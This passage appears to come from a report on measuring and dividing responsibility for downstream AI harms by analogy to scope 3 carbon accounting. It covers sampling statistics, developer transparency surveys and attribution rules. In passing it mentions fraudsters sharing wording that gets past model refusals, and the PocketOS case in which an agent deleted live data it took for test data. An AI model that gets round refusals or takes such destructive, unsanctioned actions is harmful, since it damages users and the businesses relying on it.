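Using market-based figures is more questionable in scope 3. According to Mooldijk and Fraser (2026), in *Accounting for real decarbonisation of tech supply chains*, current rules call for location-based figures there, but Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft all use market-based ones. Apple put its manufacturing emissions for 2025 at about 8 million tonnes and gave the location-based figure, 32 million, in an annex. Mooldijk and Fraser found no location-based scope 3 figures from the other three. They want companies to publish additional measures alongside the location-based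 figure, because the location-based method gives the same result for a company that helps suppliers finance new solar farms and one that buys cheap certificates.

A developer could easily change its harm total by narrowing its definition of fraud or by no longer counting suspected cases. Readers could follow such a change if the developer published the total under both the old and new definitions for at least one year.

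### What an independent check covers

Many companies pay an accounting firm to check their environmental figures. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) states that Deloitte & Touche reviewed "specified information" in one section of the data fact sheet. That description does not cover the rest of the fact sheet or the narrative report. In American practice, a review gives only limited assurance, meaning the accountant found no sign that the figures need material changes. After a fuller examination, the accountant gives a positive opinion that the figures are fairly stated.

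In both kinds of engagement, the accountant checks the figures against a stated method. Two scope 2 totals could both pass even if one were four times the other, because they are calculated under different rules. An assurance provider can also approve a spend-based estimate without making it more specific.

Under GHG Protocol's draft, companies would label their scope 3 data as verified, partially verified or not verified. The proposal had 87% support in the working group, which did not make verification compulsory because smaller firms may not be able to afford it. For an AI inventory, an assurance provider could confirm that the developer drew its sample at random, that reviewers followed a written definition of harm and that the sums were right, but those records would not be enough to confirm that anybody had lost money.

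### From emission factors to harm rates

The AI version of the estimate has three terms:

expected harm = number of uses × harmful events per use × average severity

The number of uses is the activity data, and the incident rate and average severity together take the place of the emission factor. A developer should calculate harm separately for each kind of use and then list or add the results, because a companion app and a coding agent will have different incident rates and different kinds of harm. Average severity is the least reliable term. Many harms have no common unit, so the developer may only be able to estimate the number of events, and for rare catastrophes there may be no past events to average.

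For a hosted model, the developer can count requests, so the activity data are better than most manufacturers could hope for.

The harm rate is difficult to estimate because it lacks the physical basis of an emission factor. Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kg of carbon dioxide, whoever is driving, because the fuel contains a nearly fixed amount of carbon. The factor for grid electricity changes, but engineers can track it as power plants open and close. A harm rate rises when fraudsters find and share a wording that gets past the model's refusals, and falls when the developer blocks that wording. It can also change overnight when a new version replaces the old one, even if the users and their requests stay the same.

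Other companies can change it too. Now that Railway delays such deletions, the PocketOS agent's mistake would probably do much less damage, without any change by Anthropic.

The scope 3 standard advises companies to check whether their data match the technology, time and place of the activity. A harm rate from last year's model would fail the first two checks, and one measured only on English conversations might fail the third. An estimate based on spending would be worse. If a developer multiplied its revenue by an industry-wide rate of harm per dollar, halving its prices could halve the estimated harm, and the estimate for a free model would be zero.

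The proposed tiers could apply to AI harms with small changes. The top tier would cover rates that the developer measured on its own traffic with the current model, and the next would cover rates borrowed from an older version, another company or a laboratory test. A developer that based its estimate on revenue would have to disclose that.

### An invented example

Suppose a developer handles 500 million conversations in a year and wants to know how many involved its model helping someone write a fraudulent message. Trained reviewers read a random sample of 20,000 conversations and find six that did.

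Each conversation in the sample represents 25,000, so the six harmful ones give an estimate of 150,000 harmful conversations, or 0.03% of the total. Six is a small count, though, and another random sample might easily have contained three or ten. The usual way to express this uncertainty is a Poisson interval, which applies to counts of rare, independent events. For a count of six, the 95% interval is about 2.2 to 13.1, which scales up to about 55,000 to 326,000 harmful conversations.

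If the next year's sample contained three harmful conversations, the developer could not reliably claim to have halved fraud, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about half the time even if the underlying rate had not changed. If the sample contained no harmful conversations, up to about 75,000 in the full year would still be plausible.

Precision depends mainly on how many harmful conversations the reviewers find. To get within about 10% of the true number, they would need to find nearly 400, which means reading about 1.3 million conversations. At two minutes each, that is more than 40,000 hours of work. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly marked one harmless conversation in every 10,000 as harmful, about two of the six would be errors.

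An automatic classifier is appealing because it can read every conversation. The results below assume that 150,000 conversations are harmful, and that the classifier catches 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 99.9% of harmless ones (its specificity).

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 135,000 | 15,000 |
| Harmless | about 500,000 | about 499.4 million |

The classifier flags about 635,000 conversations, but only about 21% of them are harmful. A developer that published the number of flags as its harm total would overstate the true figure more than fourfold. The classifier wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a thousand, but there are so many harmless conversations that the false alarms outnumber the real cases.

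The developer can correct for this if it knows the error rates very precisely. If the true specificity were 99.88% instead of 99.9%, the same 635,000 flags would imply about 39,000 harmful conversations, roughly a quarter of the original estimate. A few thousand harmless test conversations would be too few to distinguish between those two specificities.

A better use of the classifier would be to select conversations for people to review. If reviewers checked a random 2,000 of the flagged conversations, they would find about 425 harmful ones and could estimate the total number of correct flags at 135,000, plus or minus about 11,000. The number of harmful conversations the classifier missed would remain poorly known, because reviewers could expect to find fewer than one among 20,000 unflagged conversations. A fair report would give the estimate of correct flags with its margin of error and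 describe the estimate of missed conversations as largely a guess.

### From harmful conversations to harm

All of these numbers are counts of conversations, and a fraudulent message harms nobody until someone receives it and acts on it. The user who requested it may have been a bank employee preparing a training course, or a fraudster who never sent it. A recipient may delete the message, or pay and get the money back. But one conversation can also produce a message that goes to thousands of people.

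To estimate the losses from 150,000 conversations, the developer would need several more figures. Suppose one conversation in ten leads to someone sending a message, each message reaches 100 people, one recipient in 1,000 pays, and the average loss is £500. Then 1.5 million people receive a message, 1,500 of them pay, and they lose £750,000 in total. If one recipient in 10,000 pays, the loss is £75,000. If one in 100 pays, it is £7.5 million. This assumption alone changes the estimate by a factor of 100, compared with a factor of six for the sampling interval, and the developer's own logs would rarely help to narrow it. Without outside figures, the developer can defensibly report only the number of harmful conversations, labelled as such.

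Harm can also come from a conversation that looks harmless. A reviewer of the PocketOS session might have seen only an agent deleting what it took to be test data. With a sample of one conversation in 25,000, reviewers would almost certainly not have seen the session at all.

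## What developers can observe and what they publish

A developer can sample only the conversations it holds, and how many it holds depends on how it releases the model. Suppose an employer uses a model to rank job applicants, and the model tends to rank older applicants lower. The employer might use the developer's own chatbot, recruitment software that calls the developer's API, a version resold by a cloud company, the API under a contract that forbids the developer to keep data, or an open-weight copy on its own server. Older applicants are harmed equally in each case, but the developer may have a record of every ranking or of none, depending on which route the employer used.

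### Five release routes

If a recruiter pastes CVs into the developer's own chatbot and asks it to rank the applicants, the developer can log the account, the request, the answer, the model version and any complaint. It can also follow one account over several months, which it would need to do to notice a user becoming more dependent on the chatbot. Privacy law and the company's own promises limit how long it keeps this text and which staff may read it, and users can often delete their chats. The log ends with the ranking, so only the recruiter knows whether the lowest-ranked applicants got an interview. A rejected applicant may never learn that a model was involved.

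When a software company builds recruitment software on the interface, the developer still processes every request, but its customer is the software company. Requests from hundreds of employers may arrive under one account. Unless the software company passes on a label for each employer, the developer can't tell one firm with 10,000 applicants from 1,000 firms with ten each. Business contracts also tend to restrict how the developer may use the text, and the developer often deletes logs within weeks. This makes bias harder to detect, because a single ranking rarely proves anything and someone has to compare many rankings with the applicants' ages. The software company knows how it instructed the model and what employers complained about.

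Some cloud companies resell access to developers' models, as Amazon does with Anthropic's. A cloud company may run the model on its own machines and not share customers' requests with the developer, which then learns little more than the volume of use it is paid for. The cloud company often promises customers that it won't read their requests either. A harmful request could therefore go unseen by anyone at either company, even though both have safety teams.

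Banks, hospitals and law firms often ask for contracts under which the developer deletes requests and answers as soon as it has processed them. The developer can still run an automatic classifier on each request as it arrives and, if the contract allows, keep a count of the flags. But its reviewers can't read what the classifier flagged. In the invented fraud example, the developer would know that the classifier had flagged 635,000 conversations, but couldn't find out that only 21% of the flags were right. The customers who want these contracts also tend to make decisions where mistakes can do serious damage.

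With an open-weight copy, only the employer can have logs, and it may never have turned logging on.

A developer that sells mainly through resellers will therefore know of fewer harms than one with a popular chatbot, even if its models are no safer. Readers could allow for this if each developer published the share of its use that it can inspect, by release route. A developer that counts 500 harmful events but can examine only 10% of its traffic has probably missed more than a developer that counts 500 and can examine 90%.

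### Three surveys of what developers disclose

Developers also publish much less than they can observe. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) is the closest thing to a survey of downstream reporting. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include AI companies, universities and civil society groups. Its report covers 13 developers of foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many uses) and draws on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. The 13 include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Smith, 2026, *Report on foundation model impacts released*). The reviewers broke four practices into 19 smaller activities and rated progress between 2025 and 2026.

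| Practice | Progress by the leaders | Progress by the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Share usage information | Significant | Limited or moderate |
| Enable and share research on societal impact | Moderate | Moderate |
| Report incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Share user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

Partnership on AI rates the rest of the field's progress on sharing usage information as "limited" in one version of a table and "moderate" in another. The ratings measure change over a year, so a company could make moderate progress and still publish very little.

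The reviewers found that the public knows more than ever about how people use AI and how it might affect jobs, but still doesn't know how common harms and serious incidents are. This is roughly what one would expect from voluntary reporting, since publishing data on how customers use a model also helps advertise it. The reviewers also found that companies put more effort into collecting feedback about security risks than about wider safety concerns. Companies increasingly share information privately, which both voluntary commitments and recent laws encourage. Private reports may help regulators, but deployers can't use them to choose between models.

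A second survey appears to show that transparency is getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each item disclosed. The average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024.

Much of that drop could come from changes in how the assessment was done. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same between the two editions. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, making several of them stricter. The set of companies changed too, and only seven submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before, so the researchers had to search for the other six companies' disclosures themselves. The researchers list changes in score for six companies, all of which scored lower than in 2024, by between two points (Amazon) and 37 (Mistral), but the two years' scores are not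 directly comparable. Some companies did clearly disclose less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

In 2025, the companies earned on average 25% of the available points for usage data and 29% for impact. Six of the 13, including Google and Meta, scored zero on usage data, and no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its main model. Outsiders therefore lack even the number of uses, which is the easiest term in an estimate of expected harm.

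Writer and IBM, which sell mainly to businesses, scored 100% and 80% on usage data, but both say they lack key information from deployers about how much their models are used and for what. The index gives a company credit for admitting that it lacks information and naming whoever has it, so a high score doesn't always mean the company has the data. A harm report could sensibly copy this rule, because a reader who knows which company has the missing figure can at least ask for it.

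A company could get a perfect score on impact while disclosing little about harm. Six of the seven impact indicators cover products, users and customers, and the seventh covers an assessment of the model's benefits. Elsewhere, Wan and colleagues ask whether companies disclose incidents of misuse, but not whether they disclose how many people were hurt.

Outside researchers fill part of the gap in developers' reporting. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 186 reports that developers issued when they released models and 183 later sources for evaluations of bias, privacy, environmental impact and four other topics. Developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and it had declined over time for bias and environmental impact. Of the later sources, 152 came solely from third parties, which covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance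 more thoroughly than developers did.

But outsiders can't report on a developer's data sources or the labour behind its content moderation. Developers told Reuel and colleagues in interviews that such disclosures often get low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. The researchers left effects that depend on deployment out of their count, partly because developers often don't know enough about the setting. An evaluation of the kind they counted could show that a model associates older people with poor computer skills, but not how many older people had lost a job offer because of it.

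### The strongest published figures

Some developers do publish figures on harm and misuse, and these are the nearest thing to entries in a downstream inventory.

| Type of publication | What it counts | Denominator | Other companies' deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimates of distress | Signs of distress in conversations | Weekly users, and messages | Not covered |
| OpenAI's child-safety reports | Reports and files sent to a national centre | None | Unclear |
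| Reports on malicious use | Selected groups and operations | None | Mostly not covered |
| Privacy-preserving usage studies | Topics and tasks | Conversations in the sample | Depends on the study |

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) probably provides the most informative estimates. It estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, about 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people are in more than one group. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the results a lot, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

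OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the October rate still held, about 1.35 million of them would have shown explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. Multiplying that figure by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because many of the same people would be counted repeatedly.

The 1.35 million figure also does not measure harm done by ChatGPT. Someone who mentions a suicide plan may have had it before opening the app, and the conversation may have helped them. Estimating the harm would require knowing how often the model responded badly and what happened afterwards.

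OpenAI reported that an update to GPT-5 reduced the rate of responses that fell short of its own standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the topic. It didn't publish the rate itself, so a 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In a test on suicide and self-harm, the new model met the standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for its predecessor. But OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test, so the 9% failure rate is a poor estimate of the rate in ordinary use. Clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a published failure rate would depend partly on who graded the responses.

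It is even harder for developers to find out what happened to a user after a conversation. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, which draws on a March 2026 workshop with AI companies and clinicians, lists measuring the outcomes that matter as an unsolved problem. Any assessment of a user's risk only weakly predicts suicide or self-harm, and privacy concerns limit what companies can check. A developer could learn more by contacting users later or linking accounts to medical records, but few people would accept that from a chatbot company.

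The estimates also cover only ChatGPT. They exclude companion apps that other firms build on OpenAI models, even though users of those apps might well be more likely to become attached.

### Counting reports of child sexual abuse material

American companies must report suspected child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) when they become aware of it, so this harm has better statistics than most. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, up 69% from 75,027 in the same period of 2025. The 2026 reports contained 126,226 pieces of content.

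ChatGPT may have had more users, or OpenAI may have become better at detection, so abuse didn't necessarily rise by 69%. OpenAI explains that it may send several reports about the same user or file, and that its total includes follow-up reports on serious cases. The figures also combine material that users upload with material they generate. OpenAI doesn't compare the figures with the number of users or images it checked, so they don't give a rate. It says they cover "our platforms", but doesn't make clear whether that includes products that other companies run on its models.

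Adding up such reports across companies can mislead readers. NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 1.1 million of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data intended for training its models and found possible abuse material. Amazon's reports contained nothing that investigators could use to identify an offender or a victim. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*, the company said that it had deliberately set a threshold so broad that a high percentage of the hits were false, and that it knew of no case in which its models had generated such material.

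NCMEC counted 485,000 reports labeled "Generative AI" in the first half of 2025, of which Amazon had filed 380,000. According to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the press presented this for six months as a flood of AI-made material because nobody had explained that the label could mean several things.

Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports from 2025 that involve offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. It also says that more than 275 victims of such material have been identified since 2023. That figure is the closest to a count of people harmed, but it is surely far too low because it leaves out every child who hasn't been identified. A harm report that gave only the 1.5 million figure or only the 275 would be accurate but misleading.

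### Malicious use and ordinary use

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also publish reports on fraudsters, hackers and propaganda groups that they have caught using their models. These reports usually describe selected cases, including what the group asked for and how the company responded. They help other security teams look for the same methods. They are weak as statistics because the company chooses both where to look and what to publish. If the number of cases doubles, the cause could be more crime or more investigators. Most cases also come from user accounts that the developer can inspect, so a group that runs an open-weight model on its own machines is unlikely to appear.

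Partnership on AI found that voluntary reports of security incidents speed up the detection of threats, but companies often overlook broader harms to users and society. It also found that child sexual abuse material was the only type of misuse whose prevalence the public could begin to judge from companies' reports.

Usage studies can report proportions because they count conversations out of a known total. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area because it has published findings from a million consumer conversations and an analysis of the economic tasks people use its Claude models for. In these studies, a model summarises each conversation, leaving out names and other personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size, so they can learn what share of people ask for help with code or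 homework without reading anyone's chats.

Partnership on AI's reviewers concluded that developers that host their own services can track how and why people use models while preserving privacy. This seems right for common uses, but rare harms are harder to track because the minimum group size protects people by hiding small groups. In the invented fraud example, 0.03% of conversations were harmful, or 300 in a sample of a million. If analysts could see only groups of at least 1,000 conversations, they would not see the fraud.

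Social media companies have faced similar criticism of their transparency reports, which began with Google's in 2010. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) criticizes platforms for choosing their own metrics, often not explaining how they calculate them, and rarely giving outsiders enough access to check the results. It proposes that someone other than the companies specify what the reports contain, and that each company state its methods.

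Europe's Digital Services Act did some of this for large platforms. In the first reports under the act, X had to disclose that it had more than 2,000 moderators whose primary language was English and at most two for each of several other languages, including Dutch and Polish. A company would be unlikely to volunteer that comparison. Voluntary reporting has also proved easy to abandon. Bommasani and colleagues describe a steep decline in new voluntary reporting by major platforms after 2021.

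### Tracking open-weight models

Developers of open-weight models often cite download counts, which are a poor measure of use. One company may download a model once and serve a million customers with it, while another company's automated tests may download it every night without serving any customers. The counts also exclude copies that people share or get from other sites. They are perhaps good enough to show that one model is far more popular than another.

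Model lineages add some information. People who adapt an open-weight model often upload the result to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and name the model they started from. The result may be a fine-tuned version, a small add-on file, a compressed copy or a merger of two models. Researchers can use these records to draw a family tree of models.

*Position* (Raza, Zarubiieva and colleagues, 2026) proposes using such trees to track the energy and water that a model and its derivatives use and the carbon they emit, but not harm to people. Each model's page would record its parent model, the hardware, the training time and the estimation method, and a public dashboard would add up the results. For the models' later use, the proposal relies on download counts, standard measurements of energy per query, and voluntary reports from companies that run open-weight models for others.

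The paper's own example suggests how much such totals can depend on derivatives that nobody has recorded. It takes Meta's Llama 3 family, with 146 documented derivatives, and assumes that each took between one and 500 GPU-hours to make (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). It estimates that the derivatives together used between half and three times the 7.7 million GPU-hours of the original training. But 146 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each come to 73,000, which is less than 1% of the original. Even the lower estimate would require 7,700 derivatives at 500 GPU-hours each. There may be that many, since plenty of people never upload their versions, but only 146 are documented.

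Harm would be harder to track in this way than energy. A compressed copy of a model on known hardware uses a fairly predictable amount of electricity per query, but the original model's harm rate may be worthless as a guide to a fine-tuned version's, because fine-tuning can remove the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The most dangerous versions are the least likely to be tracked. Someone who fine-tunes an image model to make sexual pictures of a classmate has no reason to upload it with a note saying which model it came from.

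A developer could still use a family tree to count the public derivatives whose makers advertise that they have removed the refusals, and report how often people download them. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers could supply the number of requests, which would reveal much more about use than downloads do. According to Partnership on AI, practical difficulties with the guidance on reporting the impacts of open models have so far reduced such reporting.

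### Asking deployers to report

Deployers have much of the information that developers lack, so a developer could ask its customers for a short annual report, much as companies ask their suppliers for emissions data. The report might cover which model version the customer uses, what it is used for, roughly how many people it affects, and any serious errors or complaints.

A developer could make this a condition of access to its interface. The condition would bind the developer's direct customers, so a recruitment software company would have to collect figures from the employers it serves. It would do little for open-weight models. In its 2025 work on the subject, Partnership on AI noted that it is difficult to establish who should track and disclose which impacts in such a complex system.

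NCMEC's experience gives some idea of how complete the returns would be, though its system has the advantage of a legal duty to report and a central office to receive the reports. More than 2,000 online companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 did so in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than three-quarters of the reports. Some of the companies that filed none may have had nothing to report. Over 10% of the industry's reports lacked enough information to establish where the offence took place. For AI firms including Character Technologies, which runs a companion chatbot, and X.AI, more than half of reports lacked this information, although NCMEC saw significant improvement from X.AI in early 2026.

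New reporting duties also increase the number of reported harms. After a 2024 law required companies to report child sex trafficking, reports of it rose by 323% in a year, and NCMEC thinks it is now getting a more realistic picture of crimes that were already happening. For the same reason, the first years of deployers' reports would probably look like a surge in AI harm.

Deployers would have good reasons to say little. An admitted error could become evidence in a lawsuit, and a firm that looked hard for mistakes would appear worse than one that didn't. Some would also have to give sensitive information to a competitor. Anthropic sells its own coding agent, so Cursor might not want to tell it how often Cursor's agent fails. An independent body could collect the reports and publish totals by type of use, but it would need funding, and hackers and litigants would want its files.

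The privacy risk depends on how much detail the deployer shares. To trace an injury to a particular answer, the developer and the deployer need a shared identifier for the request, which could also let the developer connect a named person with what they typed. Readers can sometimes identify people from small counts even without names, as when the only clinic in a small town reports one patient harmed by a wrong dose. For routine reporting, a hospital would only need to say that staff caught 12 faulty summaries and that one reached a patient. It could send those two numbers even under a no-retention contract, because it would not be sharing any patient's record.

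Surveying a random sample of deployers might produce better data than requiring all of them to report. A statistics office or a university could pick a few hundred, pay them for their time, promise confidentiality and check some of their answers against their records. The survey would miss most rare disasters, but it could estimate the rate of a common problem, such as biased rankings, with a known margin of error, and most small firms would not have to report anything.

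## Dividing responsibility for one harm among several companies

Even if every deployer sent in complete figures, companies would still have to decide how much of a shared harm each should report. In a hypothetical case, a firm sells an application for writing and sending bulk messages that runs on a developer's hosted model. Fraudsters sign up as customers and use it to cheat pensioners out of $9 million in a year. With a weaker model, the application would have produced less convincing messages, and the pensioners would have lost $3 million. Without the application, they would have lost nothing, because the fraudsters relied on it to reach them. Depending on the rule for dividing the harm, the developer could report as little as $1.8 million or as much as $9 million.

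### Inventory, consequences and blame

People often confuse three questions about a case like this: whose inventory the loss appears in, how much smaller the loss would have been without a given company, and who is to blame. The answers can be very different. An oil company's inventory includes the emissions from burning the petrol it sells. If the company closed, most drivers would buy petrol elsewhere, so emissions would hardly fall. Whether it is to blame depends on other facts, such as what it knew about climate change and what it told the public.

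Carbon accountants distinguish inventories from consequential studies. A consequential study estimates how a particular decision, such as closing a plant, would change total emissions.

*Scope 3* (2024), a policy review from the consultancy Green Strategies, calls scope 3 a "work-around" for assigning responsibility for emissions that the emitters themselves were unlikely to report. It argues that the resulting inventories are poor at tracking real changes. A company can report lower emissions by replacing one industry average with another, without having done anything to reduce them. A buyer that switches to a cleaner supplier lowers its own inventory, but total emissions fall only if the cleaner supplier gains market share, and the old supplier may simply find another customer.

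Suppose the developer in the fraud case cuts off the application maker. The developer's inventory for the next year falls by $9 million, but the application maker switches to the weaker model and pensioners still lose $3 million. The decision has therefore prevented $6 million of fraud. If the developer claimed to have prevented $9 million, it would be overstating the amount by 50%.

Blame depends on what each company knew and whether it took reasonable care, so neither figure shows who is to blame. A developer that ignored warnings about the fraud from January to December is more to blame than one that acted within a day of finding out, even if the pensioners lost the same amount. Several parties can also be fully to blame at once, so a careless company's help does not make the fraudsters any less guilty.

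### Rules from carbon accounting

The simplest rule is full attribution, under which every company that took part reports the whole harm:

reported harm of each participant = total harm

The developer and the application maker would each report $9 million. Scope 3 largely works this way along a value chain. Chapter 8 of the GHG Protocol's Scope 3 Standard gives an example in which one company makes a by-product and another uses it as a material. Each company reports its own factory's emissions under scope 1 and the other's under scope 3. This is acceptable within each report, but anyone who adds up totals across companies will count the same emissions more than once.

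Most of chapter 8 deals with allocation, which companies need when a factory makes several products but measures its emissions only as a whole. The basic formula is:

allocated emissions = total emissions of the factory × (buyer's purchases ÷ factory's total production)

If a mill emits 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide while making 500 tonnes of denim, a jeans maker that buys 100 tonnes of the fabric reports 200 tonnes of emissions. Companies can also divide emissions by revenue instead of weight. If the jeans maker buys a premium fabric and provides 30% of the mill's revenue, its share rises to 300 tonnes.

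GHG Protocol advises companies to avoid allocating emissions where they can, for example by metering each production line separately. Where they can't, they should allocate by a physical quantity if it best reflects what causes the emissions and the data exist. If not, they should use revenue or another method. Levi Strauss allocated emissions from its fabric mills by weight, from its garment factories by number of items and from its shops by floor space. Whatever the method, the shares of one factory's emissions should add up to 100%.

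These rules divide emissions among products that leave the same factory, so using them to split a harm between a developer and its customer, which are successive companies in a chain, goes beyond their purpose. For example, if the developer receives 20 cents of every dollar that customers pay for the application, it reports 20% of the loss, or $1.8 million, and the application maker reports the remaining $7.2 million.

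GHG Protocol warns that dividing responsibility by revenue can give misleading results when prices change often, when customers pay different prices for the same product, or when a price mostly reflects research or marketing costs. All three are common with AI models. As with estimates based on spending, a price cut alone would lower the developer's share. If the developer halved its price and the application maker kept charging its customers the same, the developer's share of the same fraud would fall to $0.9 million.

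Physical allocation makes more sense when an application uses models from two developers. If 70% of its requests go to one and 30% to the other, they could report $6.3 million and $2.7 million of the harm. That split would be badly wrong if the second model wrote every message to the pensioners while the first only sorted addresses. The application's logs may show which model wrote what, and would then serve as a separate meter.

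Investors need a different rule because they own part of a company rather than supply it. GHG Protocol has them report emissions in proportion to their share of its equity or debt. Banks commonly count both together:

financed emissions = (investment ÷ company value) × company's emissions

A bank that has lent $50 million to a company worth $1 billion, including debt, reports 5% of the company's emissions. If the company's value doubles, the bank's share falls to 2.5%, even if the company emits as much as before. Under the same rule, an investor that held a tenth of the application maker's value would report $0.9 million for the fraud. A developer that invested in the application maker could therefore have two figures for the same fraud, one as the application maker's supplier and one as its part-owner.

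### What each company adds

The but-for difference measures how much harm depends on a company's presence:

but-for difference = harm with everyone − harm without this company

Without the developer, the pensioners would have lost $3 million instead of $9 million, so the developer's figure is $6 million. Without the application maker, they would have lost nothing, so its figure is the full $9 million. The two figures add up to $15 million, more than the pensioners lost, because both include the $6 million loss that required both companies. The developer's figure is the right one for deciding whether to withdraw the model, but it is not a share of the total.

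The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, does produce shares. It treats the companies as joining one at a time, notes how much harm each adds on joining, and averages over all possible orders. If the developer joins first, it adds nothing and the application maker then adds $9 million. If the application maker joins first, it adds $3 million and the developer adds $6 million. The averages are $3 million for the developer and $6 million for the application maker. The general formula is:

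Shapley share = sum over all groups S of the other companies of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [harm from S plus this company − harm from S]

n is the number of companies and s is the number in S, which can be zero. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the companies in S join before this company.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total, companies that contribute identically get equal shares, a company that never adds to the harm gets zero, and the shares for two separate harms can be summed. These conditions are attractive, but the result also depends on who counts as a participant. If the fraudsters are included, and no loss occurs without them, they and the application maker get $3.5 million each and the developer's share falls from $3 million to $2 million. If the phone network that delivered the messages was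 also indispensable, the developer's share falls to $1.5 million, so a developer could halve its figure by naming more participants.

The number of cases to estimate also grows quickly with the number of companies. Two companies have four possible combinations, including neither, while the four companies in the PocketOS incident have 16, all but one of them hypothetical. If the deletion needed all four of Anthropic's model, Cursor's agent, PocketOS's access token and Railway's immediate deletion, each company would be assigned a quarter of the 30-hour outage, or seven and a half hours. The shares would be equal however careless or careful each company had been, and it is unclear how anyone would use them.

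### When a close substitute exists

Now suppose a rival sells a model almost as good as the developer's. Without the developer, the application maker would use the rival's model and pensioners would lose $8 million instead of $3 million. The actual fraud is unchanged.

| Rule | Developer, weak substitute | Application maker, weak substitute | Developer, close substitute | Application maker, close substitute |
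|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attribution | $9m | $9m | $9m | $9m |
| But-for difference | $6m | $9m | $1m | $9m |
| Shapley value | $3m | $6m | $0.5m | $8.5m |
| Revenue share | $1.8m | $7.2m | $1.8m | $7.2m |

The developer's but-for difference falls to $1 million and its Shapley share to $0.5 million, although its conduct hasn't changed. The developer could argue that the lower figures are fairer. Withdrawing the model would save the pensioners only $1 million, and a report that shows $9 million might lead readers to expect a withdrawal to save them far more.

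This is a good argument about withdrawal but a weak one about the inventory. Suppose that without any AI model the fraudsters would have written the messages by hand and stolen $1 million. AI models as a group then account for $8 million of the loss. The developer's but-for difference is $1 million, and the rival's is zero because nobody used its model. No developer would report the other $7 million. As more developers produced models of similar quality, each could report less harm, even if total harm was rising.

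The developer would also have to estimate what the application maker would have done without its model, and it has an obvious interest in a high estimate of the harm a substitute would have caused. The substitute might be an open-weight model that the same developer released a year earlier, so the developer would be using one of its products to excuse the harm from another. An oil company can't leave exhaust out of its inventory on the grounds that drivers could have bought petrol elsewhere, and there seems to be no better reason to let a developer leave out harm because the application maker could have used another model.

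Substitutes still matter when a developer decides how to respond. Refusing to serve the fraudsters prevents most of the loss if their only alternative is a weak model. If they can switch to a close substitute, refusing prevents little unless the rival also refuses, so the developer might do more good by sharing what it knows about the fraudsters' accounts.

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains that American negligence law requires a victim to show that the careless part of the defendant's conduct caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test that would have cut the pensioners' losses from $9 million to $7 million, its carelessness caused $2 million of the losses, which is a different amount from the loss that depended on its model.

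Such proof is often hard to get, and Ramakrishnan notes that courts relax the rules when strict proof would shut out a whole class of deserving victims. The best-known example is DES, a drug given to pregnant women that harmed some of their daughters years later. The daughters often couldn't tell which company had made the pills, so courts let them claim from manufacturers in proportion to market share. Courts held each manufacturer liable partly because other companies sold identical pills.

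Open-weight models raise a similar problem. Ramakrishnan notes that victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if the developer released the weights than if requests went through an interface with logs. Requiring victims to prove causation therefore gives developers an incentive to choose the riskier kind of release.

### Duties without percentages

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, distinguish companies that cause a harm, contribute to it or are directly linked to it. They give each category a different duty and do not assign shares of responsibility. The examples below come from the biased hiring case.

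| Relation to the harm | Duty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | Stop or prevent the harm and provide a remedy | An employer that rejects older applicants because of their age |
| Contributing | End its own part, use its influence over the rest and help provide a remedy | A recruitment software firm that found the bias in tests and sold the tool anyway |
| Directly linked | Use its influence over the companies involved | A developer whose model runs in the tool and that had no warning of the bias |

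The UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (2023) announced three papers on how the principles apply to generative AI. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, the OECD released guidance for companies that develop or use AI. The law firm Freshfields explains that companies following this guidance first look for risks in areas such as the type of use, the data sources and foreseeable misuse. They can then assess whether they cause, contribute to or are directly linked to each harm.

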